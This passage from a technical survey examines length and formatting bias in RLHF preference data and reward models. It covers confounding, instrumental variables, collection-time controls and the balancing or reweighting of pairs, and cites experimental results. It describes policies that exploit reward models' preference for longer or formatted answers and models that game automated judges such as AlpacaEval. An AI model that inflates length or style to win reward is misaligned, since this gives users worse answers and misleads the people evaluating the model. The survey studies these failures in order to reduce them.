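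Consistency means that the recorded label is the one the annotator would give to that pair. It can fail if the order on the screen or an earlier comparison affects the label, or if the treatment is vaguely defined. For example, "a longer answer" might be the same answer with padding or one with further analysis, and annotators may react to these differently.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *JudgmentBench*. Practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. For 300 of the pairs, the model then produced a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the better one, and twelve of the lawyers judged these pairs again. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length now favoured the weaker document as much as it had favoured the better one, and nothing else changed, length accounts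 for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance and everything else for 7.0. Yang and colleagues warn against calling the 13.3 points bias, because the longer version may also contain more useful analysis.

Unconfoundedness means that the pairs an annotator sees are independent of that annotator's preferences, given everything the dataset records. Experts who write their own prompts violate this condition. Suppose doctors write 90% of the technically worded medical prompts and prefer the short answer 80% of the time, while patients write the other 10% and prefer it 30% of the time. The short answer then wins 75% of the comparisons on technical prompts. If a patient copies a technical term from a hospital letter, a reward model given only the text predicts a 75% chance that the patient prefers the short answer, when the right figure is 30%. Expertise is the confounder because it affects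 both the wording of the prompt and the preference. Collecting more prompts in the same way does not help, but designers can record each annotator's expertise and give both groups the same prompts.

Overlap requires every relevant combination of prompt and responses to have some chance of occurring. Text cannot satisfy this literally, because almost every response occurs only once. A weaker, latent version of the condition applies if preferences depend on a response only through a few underlying features, such as correctness, completeness and length. It requires only that the combinations of those features occur, but the reward model must also recover the features from the text.

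The lawyers' original comparisons nearly fail even the latent version, because the better document was longer in 99.3% of them, which would have left an adjustment almost no pairs in which it was shorter. From the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in word count to the quarter with the largest, the better document won 64.0%, 67.1%, 70.7% and 65.7% of the time. Reversing the gap lowered the better document's win rate by 27 points, but an analyst who saw only the nearly flat trend across these quarters might have concluded that length hardly mattered. Yang and colleagues suggest that judges may respond more to which document is longer than to how much longer it is.

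*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* describes a similar risk in one of its experiments, where training lengthened a model's answers by 1,883 characters on average. The model may have produced too few short answers for its length-controlled win rate to be reliable. Prompting it for shorter answers would provide more of them.

### Length in a summary and in a tutorial

A single correction for length treats all prompts alike, though 300 extra words can ruin a summary and may be the steps a beginner needs in a tutorial. Suppose 100 more words improve a tutorial by 0.5 and worsen a summary by 0.5, and three-quarters of the prompts ask for tutorials and the rest for summaries. The average effect is +0.25. After subtracting that average everywhere, the reward for 100 more words is +0.25 in tutorials and −0.75 in summaries, when it should be +0.5 and −0.5.

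Liu and colleagues' definition avoids this problem in principle, because it treats a value that depends on the prompt as part of quality, not part of the artefact. But a word count does not separate the two. Prompts can also specify a length, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out.

A stricter standard is possible when answers are right or wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) defines an unbiased reward model as one that picks the correct response equally often whether that response is short or long. Some reward models whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity showed the opposite bias, preferring concise wrong answers to correct ones. A correction can therefore overshoot even where extra length has no value of its own.

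### Whether a taste for style is an error

RLHF is supposed to give people answers they prefer. If readers like headings because headings make a text easier to scan, developers who remove that preference from a reward model replace the readers' judgement with their own. *Bias Fitting* proposes a length correction but concedes that human preferences may not be independent of length, since people often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one. According to Dubois and colleagues, the developers of AlpacaEval originally left length and style uncontrolled because human annotators had similar biases, but the leaderboard then showed that models could exploit the automated judge in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

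Medicine provides a case against deferring to annotators. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning responses were systematically longer, and preference scores were negatively associated with the safety parts of the grading rubric. A reward that reproduces those choices poorly serves patients who want safe advice, even if the annotators chose sincerely.

Optimisation is a problem even if the preference it acts on is harmless, because it can exaggerate that preference. In the example from the first section, people chose the long answer 55% of the time, but the resulting policy wrote long answers 88% of the time. A policy that seldom gives short answers poorly reflects the 45% of choices that favoured them.

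*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) offers a compromise by counting as bias only the reward for length beyond what human raters give. In its simulated example, language models rate how appropriately learners phrase requests. Length correlated 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the models' scores, and the models' scores rose by 0.23 scale points relative to the human scores for each standard deviation of length. Human ratings are a sensible standard for an automated judge that stands in for human raters, but they are less useful for a reward model trained on human labels, because comparing against them cannot reveal a bias that the humans share.

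A better test is whether annotators would keep their choice after checking what the extra text contains. An annotator who still wants the headings after reading both answers closely has expressed a preference, while one who chose the longer answer because it seemed more accurate, and would switch after finding its errors, has made a mistake. Existing labels rarely distinguish these cases, so applying the test usually requires new judgements.

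### Instrumental variables

Economists can estimate an effect without measuring the confounders if they find an instrument, a variable that shifts the cause, has no connection with the confounders, and affects the outcome only through that cause. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the usual calculation, two-stage least squares, in which the analyst predicts the cause from the instrument, then regresses the outcome on the prediction. The analyst can use data to check whether the instrument shifts the cause, but the other two conditions are untestable and need an argument.

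Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes this method as a remedy for reward hacking. The instrument Z would be a randomly assigned response template that constrains format independently of content. With D for the response and Y for the true preference, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{\mathrm{IV}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,D)}$$

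and its purpose is to isolate the effect of quality. The suggested instrument does not suit that purpose. A template that changes the format and leaves the content alone does not shift quality, so if D stands for quality the denominator is close to zero. And if annotators like the format, the template affects their preference by a route that the method rules out. The same template could help to measure the effect of format, but then random assignment already does the work, and comparing win rates between templates is enough.

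Fokoué runs a simulation with double machine learning instead of carrying out the instrumental-variable estimate. Double machine learning uses flexible regressions to remove the influence of measured variables. In the simulated data, user engagement raises both the quality of the content and the length of the response, and only quality affects preference. Ordinary regression with a noisy measure of quality gave length a weight of about 0.53, while double machine learning gave it about zero, the correct value. But the procedure as described estimates a weight for content, so the zero for length comes from a decision to leave length out of the reward. That decision is correct here because the simulation sets the effect of length to zero.

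The closest existing estimate seems to come from text retrieval. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) studies whether search models give higher relevance scores to documents with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can predict easily. Its instrument is the document's source, human or language model, since a language model can rewrite a human text while keeping its meaning. The first stage predicts perplexity from the source, and the second relates the predicted perplexity to the relevance scores. The weak point is the assumption that the source affects those scores only through perplexity, because a rewrite may also change the vocabulary and structure.

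For length, the natural instrument would be a randomly assigned instruction to write, for example, 100 or 300 words. It would strongly affect length and, because it is random, would be unrelated to the annotators or the prompts. But a model asked for 300 words also explains more, so the instruction would affect preference through content as well as length. Yang and colleagues had the same problem with their lengthened legal documents.

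## Controlling the feature when comparisons are collected

A developer who commissions new comparisons can decide how style varies in them before annotators see the responses. Limiting the length of every response, or generating both responses in a pair with the same style instruction, makes the two more alike. Assigning styles at random keeps the differences but stops them from correlating with quality. The developer can also leave the responses unchanged and use instructions to try to change how annotators judge them.

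### A limit on length

An early example is OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To reduce the influence of length, the researchers kept only posts whose human-written summary had between 24 and 48 tokens, and defined the task as writing the best possible summary of fewer than 48 tokens. Labellers made 64,832 comparisons. The labellers' instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, with concision fifth.

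A limit like this is easy to apply when the task's outputs have a natural length, and it rules out the largest differences. But a 48-token summary is still twice as long as a 24-token one, and the trained policies wrote longer summaries than people did because labellers tended to prefer the longer summaries within the limit. The researchers estimated the effect of length using a logistic regression with terms for each policy and for the logarithm of the length ratio. With length held equal, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

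The reward model had a length bias too. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other people then compared each edited version with the original:

| Effect of the edit | People prefer the edit | Reward model prefers the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter summary | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| Longer summary | 88.6% | 89.2% |

The paper's main text gives a slightly larger gap for the shortening edits, 76.4% against 62.6%. Another test compared two summaries of a post, its title and the same title repeated. The larger reward model preferred the single copy only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a smaller one.

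The linear model from the earlier section helps explain why a limit may not remove the bias. Suppose annotators give each extra token a weight of c, and let v be the average squared difference in length within a pair. If the responses are equally good, the chosen one is longer by about cv/2 on average. Training then settles at

$$w_\ell = \frac{2\,(cv/2)}{v} = c$$

A fully trained reward model learns the same bias per token from a narrow band as from a wide one, because the band's width cancels, and it applies that bias to responses far outside the band. The width does affect the speed of learning, since the average update to the length weight is proportional to (v/4)(c − w_ℓ). If the typical difference in length falls from 100 tokens to 10, plain gradient descent learns the length weight 100 times more slowly, so a short training run may hide the bias.

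A narrow band also makes the weight less certain. With 10,000 pairs, the weight's standard error is about 0.0002 per token when lengths typically differ by 100 tokens, and 0.002 when they differ by 10. If one response is 300 tokens longer than the other, the resulting uncertainty in the margin is 0.06 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

### When the two responses are always equally long

Developers can go further by giving both responses the same instruction, such as "about 150 words of plain prose". Models often miss such targets, so someone has to discard or regenerate responses that don't comply. If the lengths match exactly, annotators cannot reward length, but the labels also contain no information about what length is worth. Take any reward r and add any function h of the response's length ℓ(y):

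$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + h(\ell(y))$$

Both responses in a pair get the same addition, so the margins don't change and the two rewards fit the data equally well. Suppose h adds 0.01 per token. If a policy lengthens an answer by 300 tokens without improving it, the reward stays the same under r but rises by 3 under r′, which gives the longer answer a predicted 95% chance of beating the original.

Factors other than the labels then determine how the reward depends on length. In a linear model, the length weight receives no gradient, so it keeps its initial value, or shrinks to zero if training penalises large weights. In a neural network, updates that help it recognise correctness also alter features that respond to length, and pretraining determines how the two are connected. Stiennon and colleagues started from a summarisation model, added an output layer with random weights, and trained between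 3 and 10 versions because initialisation and data order affected the results. They kept the version that did best on a development set. This selection can't determine the length weight if the development pairs are also matched in length, because r and r′ are equally accurate on them.

Matching length within each pair still lets it vary between prompts, which a single limit for the whole dataset does not. If some pairs have 50-word answers and others 500-word answers, the reward model can learn to recognise errors in both, although it still cannot learn which length is better. If the whole dataset is limited to 50 words and the policy later writes 500, nobody has tested whether the reward model recognises errors in such long answers or how it scores their length.

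A reward model does not always fail on summaries outside the length band. On summaries of news articles, the reward model trained on Reddit agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). These summaries came from a different domain and were often longer, but they were not written by a policy optimized for high scores at those lengths. A length limit chosen for one task can also teach a policy the wrong length for another. The Reddit-trained policy's news summaries averaged 175 characters, while the reference summaries averaged 314, and a regression estimated that another 100 characters would have raised the policy's rating by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

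### Assigning styles and prompts at random

Random assignment keeps the feature varying, so its weight is not left undetermined. For each prompt, the developer randomly and independently picks a style for each response, such as short or long, and plain or formatted. The same model writes both responses, and annotators see them in random order. Half of the pairs then differ in length, and the longer response is no more likely than the shorter one to come from a stronger model or a more careful writer.

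If the assigned style changes nothing but style, the correlation ρ between differences in length and quality is zero, and the earlier formula for the length weight reduces to

$$w_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu_\ell$$

When annotators care only about quality, the mean length difference μ_ℓ is also zero, and so is the length weight. This holds even for a reward model that measures quality poorly, because length no longer helps to predict quality. Random assignment would therefore remove the length weight of 0.23 in the earlier example, where the labels were clean but the quality feature was noisy.

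This approach would measure annotators' own preference for length but not remove it. If the longer response wins 60% of the pairs that differ in length, and other differences are small, annotators are giving it a bonus of about 0.4 in the margin. The developer still has to decide whether to keep that bonus or subtract it.

As with the instrumental variables in the previous section, the 60% includes the value of any content the longer response adds. It also averages over tasks as different as tutorials and summaries, so developers need enough pairs of each style within each type of task. The number of styles doubles with each added binary feature, from four with two features to 32 with five, and annotators spend time on odd combinations such as a 500-word answer to a yes-or-no question.

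Developers can also assign prompts to annotators at random, so that people don't judge only answers to their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that this removes the confounding in the previous section's example of doctors and patients. If equal numbers of doctors and patients judged the technical prompts, the short answer would win 55% of the time instead of 75%. That figure no longer depends on who wrote the prompts, but it isn't the rate for either group. Annotators who didn't ask the question also may not know what the asker needed or how to check a technical answer, so they may rely more on presentation.

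### Telling annotators what to ignore

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, let summaries differ in length but asked labellers to treat each summary's length as a budget and choose the one that used its budget better. A 200-token summary therefore had to be good enough to justify being twice as long as a 100-token one. The people who wrote example summaries worked to varied length targets, so that the models would also produce summaries of varied lengths.

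Wu and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on judged quality. From labels that follow the budget rule, the reward model can learn that length has no value in itself, which it can't learn from equal-length pairs. However, these labels also prevent it from learning when a shorter summary would serve a reader better. The researchers set separate hard limits of 128 to 384 tokens. The contrast with the Reddit result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the task and the limits also changed.

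Rules for general-purpose assistants are harder to write, since formatting is sometimes useful. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators ranked responses by instruction-following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. The guidelines penalised unnecessary verbosity and favoured the shorter response when everything else was equal. But they also favoured better formatting, and a major difference in readability and formatting justified the strongest rating, "much better". One of the training losses weighted each pair by preference strength, from 1 to 3, so a pair decided by formatting could count as much as three pairs with a slight preference. In one worked example, the longer, formatted answer beats the plainer one because of its style and additional facts.

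Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and discarded 10% of the pairs because even those ratings were too far apart. They discarded another 22% because the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.489 to 0.878. This filtering removes disputed labels, but it does not remove a formatting preference that all the annotators share.

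The annotators also explained their choices in writing, and a language model found stylistic reasons in only 5.9% of the explanations. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guidelines worked, but their stylistic category covers qualities such as friendliness, humour and persuasiveness. Verbosity had its own category and appeared in 23.6% of the explanations, while 13.5% discussed structure. Annotators may also have been influenced by a heading without realising it, in which case their explanations would not mention it.

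The policies trained on this dataset did not all change in the same direction:

| Policy | Mean response length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,729 | 38.1% |
| DPO, three versions | 1,497–1,515 | 40.4–41.1% |
| PPO | 1,843 | 43.8% |
| REINFORCE | 2,200 | 57.6% |

DPO, which learned directly from the labels, shortened responses by about 13%, as expected from rules against verbosity. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, lengthened them by 27% when it optimised the reward model. That reward model had started from another one trained on helpfulness ratings of single responses, so a bias toward length in those ratings could have carried over. The more intensive optimisation could also have caused the increase. Wang and colleagues cite the high length-controlled win rate as evidence that the extra text was meaningful, but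 that measure does not correct for the formatting that annotators were told to prefer.

To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers would have to label the same responses twice, once with the rules and once without, and train a policy on each set of labels. Few studies have directly tested how a collection rule affects a policy's behaviour in this way.

### Experiments on the annotators

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different instructions. Participants compared routes in a simple driving game, so the results are evidence about whether instructions can change judgements, but not about length or style. The researchers wanted participants to judge a route either by its partial return (the points collected along it) or by its regret (how far its decisions fell short of the best available).

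In one experiment, with ten people in each group, participants learned to calculate either partial return or regret and practised with feedback. Their choices then followed the intended rule significantly more closely than the control group's. When people trained in the first game judged routes in a new one, the effect persisted for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game tired people out. Annotators of language model responses constantly face new topics, so they may also stop following a rule that takes effort to apply.

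Changing only the question had weaker effects. Some participants answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others chose the path with "better immediate outcomes" or the one showing "better decision-making". With nine people per group, only the outcomes question produced a significant shift, which was small. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage a third rule instead produced a significant shift towards regret.

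People trained on partial return followed that rule more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor behaviour. The researchers attribute this to identifiability, meaning that even labels that followed the rule did not determine the reward well enough. The undetermined length weight is the same kind of problem.

### Checking labels at scale

Annotators can also receive better means of checking an answer, so that they depend less on how it looks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested this on language model responses. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model with each set. The scores are averages over several benchmarks:

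| Labels added to the starting data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| Annotators saw only the conversation and the responses | 71.4 |
| They also saw a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 |
| They also used search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from guidelines alone is barely distinguishable from differences between the sets. The gain is clearer for the full procedure, which required a web search for factual claims and running the code in programming answers. The average score does not measure how much of the gain came from reduced reliance on style.

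Checking every pair this carefully would be too expensive for a large dataset. Liu and colleagues combined human checks with automatic ones, starting from a pool of 40 million existing pairs. Over eight rounds, they found the human-checked pairs that their reward model predicted incorrectly or with low confidence, and retrieved similar pairs from the pool. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with human-checked examples in the prompt. This first stage produced about a million pairs. In a second stage without human annotators, they used reward models to check the remaining labels and language models to judge pairs where the best reward model's prediction differed from the label. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

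In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding checked pairs steadily raised the scores. *Patterning in Practice*, in which Wang and colleagues instead reweight existing pairs, describes such curation as industry practice but notes that high-quality preference data is expensive. A style bias shared by the models that check the labels can also survive the automatic stage.

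On RM-Bench, the drop from Normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, to Hard pairs, where the incorrect one is more elaborate, shows how much style still matters:

| Reward model | Normal | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 74.2% | 49.3% | 24.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference model, 70 billion | 76.5% | 47.8% | 28.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 78.0% | 54.8% | 23.2 |
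| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 85.7% | 70.1% | 15.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 95.0% | 86.5% | 8.5 |

An experimental version of the last model, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, scored 93.5% on Hard. A smaller drop does not necessarily mean a smaller bonus for style, because a model that detects errors more confidently can give the same bonus and still rank the correct answer first. The HelpSteer2-Preference model's large drop is harder to justify by its formatting rule, because its annotators were told to put correctness before formatting.

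The three Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the table were trained on the same 26 million curated pairs, but the two with 8 billion parameters differ by 16 points on Hard. The choice of pretrained model therefore still had a large effect.

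## Matching, balancing and reweighting existing pairs

Many developers train reward models on preference pairs that someone else collected, so they cannot control what the annotators compared. They can still choose which pairs to use, by matching or balancing, and how much each pair counts, by weighting.

### Three operations on a thousand pairs

Matching needs a single rule: set a tolerance, such as 10 tokens, and drop every pair with a larger difference in length. Balancing takes four steps:

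1. Compute the difference in length for each pair.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by the size of that difference.
3. In each bin, count how many pairs the longer response won and how many the shorter one won.
4. Discard pairs at random from the larger group until the two groups are equal.

Weighting uses the same counts. Suppose a bin contains n pairs, and the longer response won n₊ of them and the shorter one won n₋. Each pair won by the longer response gets a weight of n/(2n₊), and each pair won by the shorter one gets n/(2n₋), so each group carries half of the bin's total weight. Training then minimises the weighted average of the usual loss.

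Here are the three operations on 1,000 invented pairs, of which the longer response won 60%:

| Difference in length (tokens) | Longer won | Shorter won | Pairs left after matching | Pairs left after balancing | Weight if longer won | Weight if shorter won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10–50 | 180 | 140 | 0 | 280 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| 50–150 | 200 | 120 | 0 | 240 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
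| 150–250 | 120 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 200 | 800 | | |

Matching loses 800 pairs and balancing loses 200. Weighting loses none, but unequal weights make estimates noisier, as if the dataset had shrunk. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,080, or about 926 pairs. Weighting therefore loses the least data of the three methods when the imbalance is moderate, but it cannot supply missing comparisons. If the longer response won 993 of 1,000 pairs, about the same imbalance as in the legal documents discussed earlier, balancing would keep 14 pairs and weighting would give an effective sample size of 28.

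Matching also discards many pairs from real datasets. In Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public dataset, Wang and colleagues count 17,029 pairs out of 74,508 whose responses differ by fewer than 30 words, so matching at that tolerance would discard 77% of the data. Like collecting equally long responses, it would also leave little evidence of how much length should count. Perhaps for these reasons, published tests of matching alone are hard to find. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) comes closest. It generates new pairs of similar length and different content, but combines them with pairs of similar content and different length.

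### Balancing on three datasets

Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets in bins of 10 tokens and compared the results with two other changes to the data.

Confidence truncation trains an ordinary reward model, averages each pair's margin over several epochs, and then trains a new model on about half of the pairs. The reported version keeps pairs with low margins, aiming to remove the easy pairs in which length could predict the preferred response.

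Random pairing took a prompt with its rejected response and labelled that response as better than a chosen response to another prompt. These pairs added 25% to the data. The table also gives the average per-prompt correlation between reward and length.

| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
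| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Confidence truncation | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
| Random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell by 8 to 9 points, and on WebGPT the reward model did little better than guessing. On RLCD, accuracy fell by 7 points and the correlation barely changed. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that length bias does not come only from the imbalance in the data. Alternatively, the balanced model may have learned to reward something that accompanies length in the policy's own responses, since balancing acts on the training pairs while the correlation is measured on new samples.

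Random pairing did best on accuracy, and it also changes the length balance, although the researchers did not design it to target length. In each new pair, a response that lost its original comparison is preferred to one that won. If chosen responses are longer on average in the original data, they are therefore shorter by the same average amount in the new pairs. Adding new pairs equal to 25% of the original number reduces the overall mean difference by 40%. The method is thus partly a mild form of length balancing that discards no data.

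The researchers then trained policies with PPO against each reward model. Simulated annotators, which were OpenAI language models, compared each policy with the one trained on the original data:

| Policy | WebGPT tokens | WebGPT win rate | Stack tokens | Stack win rate | RLCD tokens | RLCD win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 42% | 203 | 42% | 59 | 37% |
| Original data | 230 | 50% | 257 | 50% | 94 | 50% |
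| Balanced | not reported | not reported | 148 | 57% | 82 | 44% |
| Confidence truncation | 141 | 44% | 244 | 44% | 97 | 50% |
| Random pairing | 139 | 49% | 256 | 58% | 112 | 44% |

On Stack, the balanced reward model produced a policy that wrote shorter responses than the starting model and still won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy. This is a strong result for balancing because automated judges tend to favour longer answers. The balanced reward model was also 8 points less accurate than the original, so accuracy can be a misleading way to choose a reward model. Random pairing on Stack improved the win rate without shortening the responses. On RLCD, the balanced policy was shorter than the standard one but lost more often than it won. No single intervention worked on all three datasets.

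### Why accuracy falls

One explanation for the loss of accuracy is that balancing removes too much. Let δ be the first response's length minus the second's, and let p(δ) be the share of original pairs with that difference which the first response won. Balancing keeps the first response's wins at a rate proportional to 1/p(δ) and its losses at a rate proportional to 1/(1 − p(δ)). By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the first response wins become

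$$\text{log-odds}_{\text{balanced}} = \text{log-odds}_{\text{original}} - \log\frac{p(\delta)}{1-p(\delta)}$$

Weighting and balancing both subtract the entire advantage that longer responses have in the raw win rates. In the last bin of the worked example, the longer response won 75% of the time, so balancing lowers its margin by ln 3, or about 1.1. This is correct if annotators were simply rewarding length. But some longer responses won because they were better, and balancing subtracts that advantage too.

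In the two-feature example from the earlier section, where annotators judge quality alone, forcing the mean length difference from 0.2 to zero while holding everything else fixed moves the length weight from zero to −0.53. In practice, discarding pairs to balance length also lowers the mean quality difference from 0.4 to about 0.3, because the longer response was also better in a disproportionate share of the discarded pairs. The weights are then 0.80 for quality and −0.40 for length, so the reward model penalises length even though the annotators did not.

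This overshoot also occurs when annotators are biased toward length. In the version of the example where they gave quality a weight of 0.67 and length a weight of 0.27, balancing moves the length weight to about −0.33. A mean length difference of about 0.17 would produce a length weight of zero. Complete balance is the right target only if length and quality are uncorrelated.

Results from *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) can be used to test this explanation. They repeated the balancing experiment on WebGPT with a different starting model, Vicuna-7B, and the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to −0.11. They also split the test pairs by the relative length of the two responses, into "length-sensitive" pairs, where annotators favoured the longer response, and "length-neutral" pairs. The next table compares the error rates on these two groups with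 those the two-feature example implies when differences in quality and length are normally distributed. Each cell gives the figure before and after balancing.

| | Accuracy | Errors where the longer response won | Errors on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: annotators judge quality alone | 65% → 63% | 23% → 39% | 53% → 35% |
| Example: annotators also reward length | 65% → 60% | 16% → 42% | 63% → 37% |
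| WebGPT experiment | 62% → 59% | 19% → 44% | 64% → 37% |

The experiment fits the explanation well. Before balancing, the reward model made far more errors when the longer response had lost. Afterwards, it made more errors when the longer response had won, as expected of a model that penalises length. The results are closer to the example with biased annotators, but this is partly coincidence, because the example's weights were not chosen to resemble WebGPT.

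Bu and colleagues conclude that balancing suppresses a legitimate preference for longer answers to some questions. Their error rates cannot establish how much of the preference was legitimate, because they defined the two groups by which response won. Any method that makes a reward model rely less on length will therefore tend to increase errors in the first group and reduce them in the second. In the more informative example with biased annotators, removing only the annotators' bonus for length would lower accuracy by less than one point, while complete balancing lowers it by about five, so most of the loss comes from removing more than the bonus.

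Overcorrection probably doesn't explain all of the 9-point fall that Singhal and colleagues saw on the same dataset, since Bu and colleagues found a fall of only 3 points. Lost data may have contributed. The shorter response won 44.3% of the WebGPT pairs, so balancing must have discarded at least 11% of them. On RLCD, it must have discarded at least 26%.

Training on the balanced reward also made some policies' responses too short. In the Vicuna experiment, responses averaged 198 tokens from the starting model, 261 from the policy trained on the ordinary reward, and 125 from the policy trained on the balanced reward. GPT-4o preferred the balanced policy in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 45%, with the rest tied. Most of this deficit came from the length-sensitive group, where the balanced policy won 20% and lost 56%, compared with 30% and 34% in the length-neutral group. GPT-4o's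 own bias toward longer responses may explain some of the deficit. Still, the balanced reward models for Vicuna and Stack both gave scores that had a slightly negative correlation with length, and the policies trained on them wrote less than their starting models. On RLCD, where the correlation had stayed positive, the balanced policy wrote more than its starting model.

### Partial balance and propensity scores

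If complete balance overshoots, partial balance is a natural alternative. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use a version with an adjustable strength. They train small reward models on separate aspects of quality, such as honesty and helpfulness, and use them to select pairs on which the aspects agree. A length bias in these reward models would distort the selection. To reduce it, they divide the pairs into those where the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, a fraction f₊ of the data, and the rest, f₋. The first group's adjusted share is

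$$\hat f_{+} = \frac{e^{f_{+}/\tau}}{e^{f_{+}/\tau}+e^{f_{-}/\tau}}$$

where τ is a temperature. If f₊ is 60% and the formula sets each group's share of the sample, a temperature of 1 gives 55%, and very high temperatures approach 50%. But a temperature of 0.5 leaves the imbalance almost exactly as it was, and 0.1 increases it to 88%, so developers have to choose τ with care.

The method accounts only for which response is longer, not for how much longer it is. In the worked example, chosen responses are about 25 tokens longer on average, using bin midpoints. Sampling 400 pairs from each side reduces this only to about 11 tokens, because the length gap tends to be larger when the longer response is chosen. A partial correction like this could be closer to the right target than complete balance, but only by accident.

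Zhang and colleagues did not test removing only the sampling, so its separate contribution is unknown. They combine it with a length penalty in the reward model's loss, and their ablation removes both. With 30% of the data selected, the policy's average score in pairwise comparisons was 1.24 with both corrections and 1.19 without them, a difference smaller than the variation between test sets. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, setting only the penalty to zero lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 13.8% to 11.7%, compared with 9.3% for training on all of the data. The two corrections together did change the selected pairs as expected, since without them the method strongly favoured pairs in which the chosen response was much longer.

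Bins become impractical for balancing several features at once. Ten length bins, combined with three possibilities each for bold text, lists and headings (more in the first response, more in the second, or equal), make 270 cells, many of them nearly empty. A standard solution in causal inference is the propensity score, the probability of receiving a treatment given the confounders. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) explains that weighting each data point by the inverse of this probability creates an artificial population in which treatment and confounders are independent. The survey applies the same idea to biased datasets by giving more weight to examples that conflict with the bias.

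For preference pairs, a developer could adapt the idea in three steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the winner from differences in length and formatting alone.
2. For each pair, record p, the probability the regression gave to the response that actually won.
3. Train the reward model with a weight of 1/p on each pair.

A pair in which a short, plain answer beat a long, formatted one would then count heavily. But the weights can become extreme. If p is 0.02, the weight is 50, and a few such pairs, some of them mislabelled, could dominate training. *Active and Passive Causal Inference Learning* (2023) points out that inverse weighting can have a higher variance than other weighting schemes even when the true propensity is known. Overlap weighting, one of the alternatives, uses 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. In the worked example it raises the effective sample size slightly, from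 926 to 935, and its advantage grows as the imbalance worsens.

No published study seems to have weighted preference pairs by a propensity score to remove length bias. Reward models have been trained with learned weights for other purposes. For example, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies them to Bradley-Terry reward models because preference data is noisy and comes from many sources. Propensity weighting on style would also run into overcorrection, because a regression that contains only style features attributes to style any quality that accompanies it. Balancing style separately within groups of pairs that have similar differences in correctness would avoid this, but it requires an independent measure of correctness.

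### Patterning: weights calculated from a benchmark

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues estimate how each training pair affects a reward model's losses on RM-Bench, then choose weights that should move those losses in a desired direction. They do not specify length or formatting as the target. Relying on style helps a reward model on the benchmark's Easy pairs but hurts it on the Hard pairs.

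The researchers first train an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the 74,508 Skywork pairs. They then sample 400 slightly different versions by continuing training with added noise and a pull back towards the original weights. For each version, they record the loss on every training pair and the average loss on each part of the benchmark.

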